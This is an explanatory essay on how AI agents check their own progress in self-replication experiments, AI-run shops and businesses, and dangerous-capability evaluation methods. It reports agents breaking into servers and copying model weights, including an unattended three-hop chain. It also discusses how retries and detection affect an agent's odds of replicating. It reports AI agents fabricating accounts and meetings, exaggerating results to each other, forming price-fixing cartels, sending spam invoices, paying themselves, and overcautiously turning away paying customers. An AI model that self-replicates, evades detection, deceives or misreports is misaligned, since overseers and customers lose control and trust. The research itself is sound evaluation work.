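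*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), from ARC Evals (now METR), was an early attempt to measure whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. The agents combined a model such as GPT-4 with software that let it run commands and use a web browser. The post *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* describes 12 tasks, ranging from looking up information on Wikipedia to conducting a phishing campaign. A programmer who repeated the test with a home-made agent commented on the post that success on the last three tasks was very unlikely, and doubted that trying them was worth the time or money.

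Google DeepMind later built self-proliferation tests on a similar idea. Testing tasks separately shows which skills an agent has, but each task starts from a state the researchers prepared. In a real replication attempt, each stage starts from whatever the agent left at the end of the previous one, including mistakes it hasn't noticed.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported a test of the whole technical sequence. An agent had to break into a server, move a model's files there, start the model and get an answer from it. The researchers made this as easy as they could. They planted one weakness in each server, left it without defences, named the target in the prompt, and provided the graphics processors and disk space that the model needed.

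The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI cannot access their own weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, so they installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead. The open models copied themselves. A run counted as successful when the new copy answered requests.

The Claude and GPT agents' instructions also required them to confirm that the copy worked before stopping. The agents could therefore run essentially the same check that decided their score, which agents on benchmarks with hidden tests can't do. Running that check makes an agent much less likely to fail without noticing.

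The table shows how far the agents got, as a share of the runs in which they did not refuse the task.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control of the server | Moved the files | Started the model | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
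| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. With only 36 runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be from 65% to 90%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. Refusals affect some of the other figures more. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all runs. Stronger models have come out since.

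### What the 81% does and does not measure

Opus 4.6 installed a weaker model rather than a copy of itself, so any further spread would have depended on that model's abilities. When Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attempted the copying, it succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server. Its copies then succeeded in 9% of runs against a second server, and copies of those succeeded in 6% against a third.

The later figures, 9% and 6%, also depended on selecting successful copies. Air and colleagues saved the state of a server after a successful replication and started the next round from that state. Because failed copies were excluded, the figures measure how often a working copy replicates, and an unattended chain would do worse. At these rates, a chain of three copies with one try at each would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

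The researchers also ran a chain without that help, giving Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention, it produced three successive copies on machines in the United States, Finland and India. This one success shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work. If each copy had the 33% chance of success measured in the main test, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time.

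Retries could raise these figures a lot because the check is so reliable. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 33% chance per attempt would produce a working copy within three attempts about 70% of the time. Allowing three attempts for each copy would then raise the chance of completing the three-copy chain from 4% to about 35%. Each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, so on a test network the extra attempts would require little besides time.

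### Small models on cheap devices

A model that needs an expensive graphics processor can only spread to machines that have one. Zhou and Freeman (2026) therefore looked at small models and cheap household devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The study, which Anthropic published in October, includes models with up to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size.

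These small models could already complete many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when combining them. For example, a model with 9 billion parameters ran a model on eight of the nine types of hardware in the test. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence, but only in simplified tests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the researchers had removed some of the security steps.

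The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the simplified test used eight cloud machines running software that imitates an Android device. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other open model in the test completed the full cycle. The devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on what would happen outside the test.

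GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, so a failed copy could not stop the model that was reading the error messages. A model that had to run on the devices it was spreading to would not have this protection.

In another experiment, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a 200-token answer to a test prompt takes about eight and a half minutes, and a small 10,000-token job takes about seven hours. Feedback that arrives within seconds on a good server would arrive too slowly here for an agent to make many attempts in a day.

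Splitting a model across several boxes also makes it harder to keep running. If the model needs all 15 boxes and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, there is a 14% chance that at least one will fail that day. So Zhou and Freeman expect this kind of replicator to be slow, doubling in number over days.

They also expect small models to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate, though they call this forecast rough. Outside experts differ on the timing. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected serious cause for worry around the summer of 2027.

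### Missing feedback or missing skill

An agent can fail at a stage because it never learns that something went wrong, or because it sees the problem and can't fix it. The Palisade results point mostly to a lack of skill. The Claude models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% on the same servers, with the same checks available. Better feedback can't explain that increase, so the newer model must have been better at collecting evidence or at acting on it.

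The agents often failed at steps where failure was easy to detect. Opus 4 gained control of the server in every run but moved the files in only 22% of them, although a missing file is easy to detect. Opus 4.5 usually moved the files and started the model, but got an answer from it in fewer than a quarter of those cases. In the rest, it couldn't repair the copy, even though the lack of an answer was the clearest sign of failure in the whole process.

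Air and colleagues attribute most of the open models' failures in the later stages to agents running out of room for text in their prompts or hitting a time limit while moving files. Neither problem comes from a lack of feedback. Air and colleagues don't regard these as limits of capability, but that seems generous to the models. A capable agent would keep its tool outputs short and check on a slow transfer before giving up, so managing these limits is part of the skill that the test measures.

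The handover between agents is a more likely case of weak feedback. For the open models, one agent broke into the server and then started a second agent to install the copy. The first agent was told only to confirm that the second was running, which is weak evidence that the second will succeed. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the first agent gained control of the server in 30 runs, but the second agent found the model's files in only 12. If the first agent had waited for the copy to answer, it could have replaced a second agent that failed. But the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which used different agent software, lost only one of 28 runs at the same point, so the weak check was probably not the only problem.

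Another study suggests that researchers can supply much of the missing skill by giving an agent ready-made tools for the replication steps. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports that the agent in this study found weaknesses in its surroundings about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those, and then replicated in 88% of cases, for an overall success rate of about 37%. Breaking in was its hardest stage, whereas the Claude models in Palisade's test broke in almost every time and lost most of their runs later. Which stage is hardest therefore depends a good deal on what the researchers have prepared.

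The small models in Anthropic's study may have failed the full sequence only because the chance of failure compounds across steps, as in the twenty-step example. Retrying each failed step would prevent many of these failures, so models that can do the individual steps but not the sequence probably either don't notice some of their failures or repeat them when they retry. The overall rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

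Some evidence suggests that agents can learn from installation feedback. In Anthropic's study, according to Engadget, each copy of a model could leave notes for the next, and the copies gradually got better at installation. Learning is easier when an attempt quickly produces either a working model or an error. Notes on how to remain unnoticed would be much less reliable, because a copy may have gone unnoticed so far without doing anything right.

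Lack of skill appears to have been the main obstacle in the stages up to a working copy, and newer models have overcome much of it. Air and colleagues ended their chain while the last copy was still working, so their results don't show how long copies would survive or whether anyone would notice them.

### How much easier the tests were than real networks

The main objection to both studies is that the researchers built networks on which the agents could succeed. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The Dispute Index reports that he also thought the setup was engineered to succeed. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied self-spreading malware since the early 2000s, told Engadget that the break-in was trivial and that even misbehaving agents would struggle against well-protected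 devices. He also objected to the term "self-replicating", because splitting a model across several devices does not put a full copy on each one.

The researchers accept much of this. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Air and colleagues point out that their servers lacked the defences that real ones would have and stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real applications rarely do. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable graphics processors that an agent can reach and break into, which their agents never had to do.

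The objection is strong for reaching a machine, keeping a copy running and remaining unnoticed, but weaker for the stages in between. Once an agent controls a suitable server, installing a model is much the same job however hard the server was to enter, unless its defences interrupt the work. The rise from 6% to 81% came almost entirely from these middle stages, because even Opus 4 had gained control of the server every time. The rise is therefore good evidence that agents have become better at installing models, but not that they have become better at entering protected networks.

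Real defences would also make the feedback worse. A protected server may drop a connection without giving a reason, and the agent can't tell this from an ordinary network fault. Defenders also set up decoy machines to study intruders. These are deliberate false passes, in the sense used earlier, because an agent that enters one may see every sign of success.

On a real network, a failed attempt can end an agent's chance to retry. Suppose an agent has a one in three chance of success per attempt, and each failure carries a 20% risk that someone notices and shuts it out for good. Its chance of ever succeeding is then at most about 71%, however many times it retries, compared with nearly 100% on a test network where failures are harmless. On a harder network, where each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the limit falls to about 21%. A perfect check on the finished copy can't raise either figure,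 because in the remaining cases the agent is shut out before it has a copy to check.

Defenders can often see evidence that the agent can't. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual use of graphics processors among the signs of replication. The files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B alone total about 119 gigabytes. Companies that run their own AI models routinely make transfers this large, so the signs are easier to spot on a network that doesn't normally carry such traffic.

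Both studies measured what agents can do when someone instructs them to replicate. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. The experts Live Science interviewed about the Palisade study were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Such an agent might also have a person to check on its copies over the following weeks, when its own feedback is weakest.

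## Why money, accounts and computing power are harder to verify

An agent can check within minutes whether a model it has installed on a server responds, but it may wait weeks to learn whether its plan to earn money for that server works, and may still be unsure then. The result depends on customers, banks and other companies, which decide on their own schedules and rarely give reasons. Luck also affects sales, so the agent can't reliably judge an offer by whether it sold. Each failed attempt costs money, and after some failures the agent loses an account it needs to try again.

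A program can read a bank balance to the cent in about a second, but the balance alone doesn't show whether a business plan is working. It may fall because the business is failing or because the business has just bought stock it will sell next month. Curious customers who won't return may also push it up for a while. To judge the plan, the agent has to estimate future sales and costs, which it can't look up.

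### Ten sales offers and ten test runs

Suppose an agent is trying to sell a service online. Each offer it writes has a 10% chance of being good. Testing an offer takes a week and $50 of advertising, which brings 100 visitors. A good offer sells to 3% of visitors on average and a poor one to 0.5%. The agent tries one offer at a time and keeps the first that makes at least two sales in its test week.

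This check passes about 81% of good offers and about 9% of poor ones. By the retry formula, an agent allowed up to ten tries ends with a good offer in 41% of cases, a poor offer that passed by chance in another 41%, and no offer in the remaining 17% or so. With a perfect check, it would find a good offer in 65% of cases, as calculated earlier.

Ten failed offers take ten weeks and cost $500. If a test suite takes three minutes and uses ten cents' worth of computing power, ten runs take half an hour and cost $1. Unlike most failed tests, a week without sales also gives no hint of the cause.

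The agent could lower both error rates to about 2% by testing each offer for four weeks and requiring six sales, but testing ten offers would then take 40 weeks and cost $2,000. Testing all ten offers at once would take only a week, but the agent couldn't use what it learned from one offer to improve the next. If it starts with $300, it can afford only six one-week tests, which lowers its chance of finding a good offer to about 33%.

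People also misread this kind of feedback. *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x* (Rijo, 2026) reports on 663 advertising experiments. In randomised comparisons, adverts raised early responses from potential customers by a median of 29%, but machine-learning methods estimated a median of 83%.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, suppliers and prices, while people restocked the fridge. It could search the web, read customers' messages, change prices at the checkout and keep notes on its balance and expected cash flow.

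The shop lost money. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It could have avoided this by comparing its prices with the cost, but it quoted prices without looking the cost up.

Customers pointed out other mistakes. One asked why Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a good point and said it would end discount codes, but resumed them within days. It also made no changes when another customer told it that its $3 Coke Zero stood next to a fridge where the same drink was free.

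Some mistakes didn't show up in the accounts. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It passed up a profit of about $85, but its balance didn't fall.

Claudius also made things up. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. Its notes once recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. An agent that relies on notes because its full history is too long to read may later treat such an entry as fact.

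In December, a second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported much better results. The business now rarely had a loss-making week and had expanded to New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes to be requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before making a customer an offer. This replaced slow feedback from the market with a check that takes seconds. The better models probably helped too, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

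Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

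The two agents also exaggerated their success to each other. In one overnight conversation, the chief executive described $527 as an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", and Claudius congratulated it. In another message, the chief executive praised Claudius for reaching 208% of a revenue target, which does not measure profit, and understated the gap to the quarterly target by $63.55.

Both agents were ready to accept an employee's proposal to fix the price of January's onions in advance, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Otherwise, they might have learned about the law only after breaking it.

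### The shop and café that followed

Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, in April 2026. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the shop is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, the business Claudius had named. The agent in charge, Luna, runs on Claude models and manages human staff. It started with $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month.

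Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. After 13 days, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing. This was weak evidence for the prediction because revenue had started from zero, and Luna acknowledged in the same post that novelty brings people in only once.

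By late summer, the shop was losing money, but reports differed on how much. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, reports a loss of $62,000 after four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the budget was left after five months, which would mean a loss of just under $40,000. Revenue was about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for use of the model. The two loss figures may be compatible if only the larger one includes the model's cost, or one report may have confused the money lost with the money left. Even an exact balance doesn't settle how much a business has lost, because someone has to decide which costs to count.

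Luna often overlooked problems that were visible in its own messages. When an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna logged "no issue", News Anyway reports. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. It dealt with a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for its policies. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close, according to Entrepreneur. It offered to send an employee money from a payment account it didn't have. Claudius had similarly invented a payment account a year earlier.

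Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, shows how misleading early results can be. In mid-May 2026, about a month after the café opened, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) described its first two weeks as a success. Three days earlier, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) had reported that the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was for setup, so these figures didn't prove that the plan was failing.

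Other mistakes were easier to check. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its prompt. The order history would have shown those earlier orders.

Andon Labs later replaced Google's Gemini with an OpenAI model that gave more weight to costs, which led to a different mistake. During the summer, the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so Mona stopped ordering fresh food. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, reported in November that the only food left was a packaged chocolate ball, and that a barista said lunch customers had come in, asked for food and left. The accounts include food waste but not the purchases those customers would have made, so Mona's decision was a success by the one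 measure it was trying to improve.

Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

### Simulated businesses

A simulation removes most of the delay. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' test of long-term business management, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It manages stock and prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with disruptions, some caused by dishonest suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model's score is an average over five such years. Unlike the owner of a real shop, evaluators can repeat the same year to separate skill from luck.

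Claude Opus 4.7 led the ranking in mid-2026, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 did worse than expected and formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs. Price fixing is illegal in most countries, so a strategy that earns money in the simulation could lead to fines for a real business.

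Agents may also behave differently if they realise they are in a simulation. According to ZenML, Andon Labs now copies the state of a real business into a simulation and continues from there. Researchers can then replay the same decision many times with realistic details, although customers' responses after the copy is made are still simulated.

### Businesses started from nothing

In the most recent test, in late November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five online businesses with $1,000 apiece in real money. The businesses ran for 77 hours. The agents could advertise but not contact strangers directly, and had to deliver every order within 24 hours. The table shows the results from *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

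| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first by spending the least. It applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

Profit over such a short period is weak evidence of whether a business has a future. The business with the most revenue, one of Fable's, took in $338 from funeral programmes but also made the largest loss, $503, according to the list in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The smallest loss, $18, came from a business that sold nothing. Some of Fable's businesses might have become profitable with more time, or they might have gone on losing money on advertising.

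The agents had too few sales to learn much from them. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 1.7%, the chance that 50 clicks produce no sale is 42%, and even at 4% it is 13%. The Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo reports in *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів* that Fable made about 63 changes to each of its five businesses, including price changes. That is more than 300 changes for 11 sales, so Fable could hardly have known which ones helped. The agents did deliver all 12 orders. Andon Labs warns that with only five businesses per model, the differences between models could be chance.

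An earlier experiment had even less feedback from customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they used tools 27,053 times but attracted only 11 real visitors and no customers. They spent about $360, plus around $2,800 on running the models. Almost all chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

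The only income was $5 that one agent, running on Grok 4.5, paid itself. A check that looked only for incoming payments would have accepted this as a sale. Another agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices worth $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, reasoning that this was legitimate selling. The payment system accepted the invoices, but that confirmed only that it had sent them. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled all the invoices after people complained about spam.

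### Identity checks and payments

To rent a server, an agent usually needs an account in someone's name and a payment method the provider accepts. The agent can easily check whether the server works, but not whether the provider will later question the payment or close the account.

In recent tests, agents met such barriers even though people had supplied the money. Around Black Friday 2026, the advertising agency Dentsu gave two shopping agents a credit card, according to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*. The agents placed 22 orders, but the bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and people had to clear them before the test could continue. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests to view its site, and another let through three of nearly 150.

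Identity checks are even harder for an agent to pass. In Sweden, almost every business step, from signing a contract to dealing with the authorities, requires BankID, an electronic identity tied to a person's national identity number. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* notes that Mona could not get one. GSMinfo reports that Microsoft's advertising service blocked Fable's account because Fable lacked verification documents, so it had to rely on Google's. Some agents also refuse to do what a form requires. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth, and Astra would not accept websites' terms on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, as Faisal reports.

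A rejection at such a barrier is clear feedback, but it rarely makes a retry more likely to succeed. An agent without the required document will be rejected each time, and repeated applications may look suspicious. One closed account can also stop several plans at once, whereas the retry formula assumes that attempts fail independently.

These barriers may fall for agents that act openly on someone's behalf. Walmart, for example, has built an entrance for shopping agents that tracks their purchases separately from people's. Companies that want agents as customers have a reason to let them in, but will probably still want to know who is responsible for payment.

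### Agents that already have money and servers

These results are not very reassuring, mainly because an agent may not need to earn money or open accounts. In Andon Labs' 77-hour test, each business started with a bank account, a debit card, a payment service and web hosting. Luna began with $100,000. If a server that can run a capable model costs $10 an hour, that sum would pay for almost 14 months without any sales. The agent would only need to check its balance and confirm that the server works, which takes seconds.

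An agent inside an organisation that runs its own models may need even less. If it already has permission to start programs on the organisation's servers, it can get computing power with a command and immediately see whether the program is running. In that case, an agent's failure to run a profitable café is poor evidence that it couldn't obtain a server.

The argument is strong for agents with broad permissions, but people who provide money or servers usually also control how agents use them. In the second phase, Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase. At Andon Market, an automatic system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. An agent that used an employer's servers for its own purposes would therefore still depend on other people's decisions, and it might not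 learn that someone had questioned the bill until they shut it down.

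## Human selection inside tests of dangerous capabilities

Ten failures in a row on a replication or money-making task are only weak evidence that an agent can't do it. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 runs will fail all ten 99% of the time, and evaluators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Such a low success rate can still matter, because anyone who starts 10,000 runs can expect about ten successes, and successful replications matter even if nobody finds them.

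Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to estimate such small chances in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on self-proliferation tasks, such as setting up an email account, installing a language model and creating a Bitcoin wallet. When an agent never completed a task, people helped it through parts of the work, and the researchers estimated how it would have done without help.

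### Restarting from milestones

The milestone method splits a task into parts that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. For the Bitcoin wallet, these are downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. Evaluators test the agent several times on each part, starting after a person has completed the earlier parts. An agent that fails to download the software is therefore still tested on creating the wallet. Evaluators then multiply the success rates on the parts to estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

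If a task has two parts and the agent completes each 5% of the time, it completes both in one run out of 400. A hundred full runs would contain no success 78% of the time, and only about five would reach the second part. Testing each part 100 times uses about as much computing power, because each test covers only a fraction of the task, and should produce about five successes on each part. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that splitting a task this way makes the estimate of the full task's success rate less variable, provided the agent must pass every part in order. In this example, the variance falls almost tenfold.

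Phuong and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each part. On a task called "Implement paper", both models failed all ten runs at all four milestones. Multiplying the observed success rates would give a probability of zero for the whole task, which is too confident after so few runs. The researchers instead assumed beforehand that every success rate was equally likely, so ten failures gave an average estimate of one in 12 per milestone. They concluded with 97.5% probability that the success rate for the whole task was below one in 2,700. Supporting a similar limit with full runs alone would have taken about 10,000 failures.

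### A person who picks the next action

For milestones that an agent failed in all ten runs, Phuong and colleagues used a second method, expert best-of-N. At each step the agent proposes 16 actions instead of one. Software ranks them by the probability the model assigned to each, and a person picks the first that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries out that action, reads the result and proposes another 16.

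The person is a selector, like the grader behind a pass@k score, but chooses single actions before the agent runs them. Expert best-of-N also charges for the selection, which pass@k does not. Choosing the action ranked i costs

$$\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big)\ \text{bits},$$

where a bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The top-ranked action costs 1 bit, the second about 2.6 and the sixteenth about 8.1. Each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone, so for a task with k steps and chosen ranks i₁ to iₖ, the estimate is

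$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

If the person picks the first action, then the second, then the first again, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/24, or about 4%. This corresponds to a total of 4.6 bits.

The formula assigns the action ranked i a prior probability of 1/(i(i + 1)) of being the right one. These probabilities add up to 1 over all ranks, and they fall slowly enough that a low-ranked choice doesn't reduce the estimate to almost nothing. But they are the same for every step of every task, however easy the step is.

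### How accurate the estimates were

Højmark and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the actual success rates of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used ten short tasks, such as fixing a program or following clues through a series of folders. They ran each task in full 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Runs with the right final answer | Runs that also passed every milestone in order | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
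|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly doubling a number | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 73% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Fixing a program and using its output | 40% | 30% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Modifying and running a script | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone method worked well when a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and the actual rate was outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven. On two of those seven, the rate was outside the interval by less than two percentage points, which could be chance, but the gaps of 35 to 40 points on the freon and folder tasks are too large to be chance.

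The script task shows that the starting state matters too, and that a clean one can make an agent look better than it is. Højmark and colleagues mostly restarted the agent from its own successful attempts at the previous milestone, and on this task those attempts were few and poor. When they restarted it from a human-written solution, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, well above the 1% of full runs that passed both milestones.

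Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks and was further off than the milestone method on nine. The main reason is that even choosing the top-ranked action halves the estimate. An agent that needed no correction over 20 steps would get an estimate of about one in a million. In the doubling task, the agent had to submit eight values, and eight top-ranked choices give 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. That matches the estimate in the table, but the agent actually succeeded 96% of the time.

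A different conversion from bits to probability wouldn't solve this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each extra step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the chance of success, so eventually the easy task has the same total as a hard one, and no formula can give the right probability for both. The totals may still help to rank agents on the same task, which is closer to their purpose as described in UK AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of the tests.

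These results are limited because each expert estimate came from only three guided runs, and because most of the tasks were ones the agents often solved, whereas Phuong and colleagues designed the methods for rare successes. On very hard steps, expert best-of-N could even overestimate the agent's chance of success, because the lowest possible factor for a step with 16 proposals is 1/272. This would happen if only one proposal in 1,000 would work and one such proposal happened to be among the 16.

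Højmark and colleagues also tried having the person count the proposed actions that would make progress, and using their share of all the proposed actions as the probability for the step. The estimates were much closer, at 70% for food sales and 24% for freon. But this method still treats every other action as a dead end.

### Mistakes the agent could have repaired

An agent can often recover from a wrong action, because feedback from the environment reveals the mistake. Suppose an agent's top-ranked command contains a misspelled file name, and its second-ranked command has the right one. In expert best-of-N, the expert skips the first command and picks the second, which divides the estimate by six. Working alone, the agent would probably have run the first command, read "file not found" and corrected the name, losing a few seconds.

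Choosing the second action counts for the same number of bits when it avoids a mistake that would have produced no error, such as using a temporary folder in the earlier booking example. In that case, the person's help may well decide whether the task succeeds. The number of bits depends only on the rank of the chosen action, so it doesn't show whether tool feedback would have replaced that help.

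The milestone method leaves more room for repairs. Within each part, the agent can read error messages and try again as usual. But in the tests by Højmark and colleagues, only the agent's first submission for a milestone counted, so an agent that submitted a wrong intermediate value and noticed the mistake a few steps later still failed that milestone.

This may explain part of the gap between the second and third columns of the table. In the folder and freon tasks, a third of all runs reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. Højmark and colleagues attribute such gaps to the many ways of solving a task that don't follow a fixed sequence. Some of those runs may have recovered from a mistake, while others may have skipped a part or guessed. The published figures don't separate these cases. As agents get better at recovering from mistakes, both methods should underestimate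 them more.

### What a failed attempt erases

An agent that keeps its completed work can also retry one milestone at a time. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this changes the meaning of a record with no successes. They reanalyse the "Implement paper" result, which had ten failures at each of four milestones. Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, they work out, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

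The record covers up to 185 attempts if the agent starts over after every failure, but only ten if it keeps each milestone it has passed.

The difference arises because an agent that always starts over must pass all four milestones in a row, whereas one that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. If the agent's true success rate were 8.8% at every milestone, it would still fail forty times in a row 2.5% of the time. At that rate, an agent that has to start over has less than a 0.3% chance of finishing within 50 attempts, while one that keeps its progress has about a 65% chance.

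In-loop verification helps determine which of these cases applies, because an agent can reliably keep its progress only if it can tell which parts worked. The method of Phuong and colleagues put an upper limit on the success of one complete run, but that limit doesn't cover a long series of retries with saved progress.

Even the limit of ten attempts holds only under strong assumptions. The agent's chance of reaching each milestone must never rise above what the tests measured, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that this condition fails if the agent improves across attempts, which useful error messages should make it do. The condition also fails if the attempts share a hidden cause of success, or if the agent finds a route that avoids a milestone.

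### How later tests replaced the expert

The public version of the self-proliferation tests from UK AISI still offers both methods. By default, it also requires a person to approve every action, for a different reason: an agent with full web access could send spam or delete files.

Google DeepMind appears to have stopped using both methods. Neither features in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which relies on automated runs for its cybersecurity tests. Agents made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and one success was enough to count the challenge as solved. Google DeepMind gave newer models more attempts to get a better signal on tasks they rarely solve. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported repeated runs on cyber tests, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*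 (2025).

The software in the Gemini tests also does a small part of the expert's work. If it can't process an action from the model, it returns the error and lets the model try again, up to five times. This catches badly formed commands, but not valid commands that don't advance the task.

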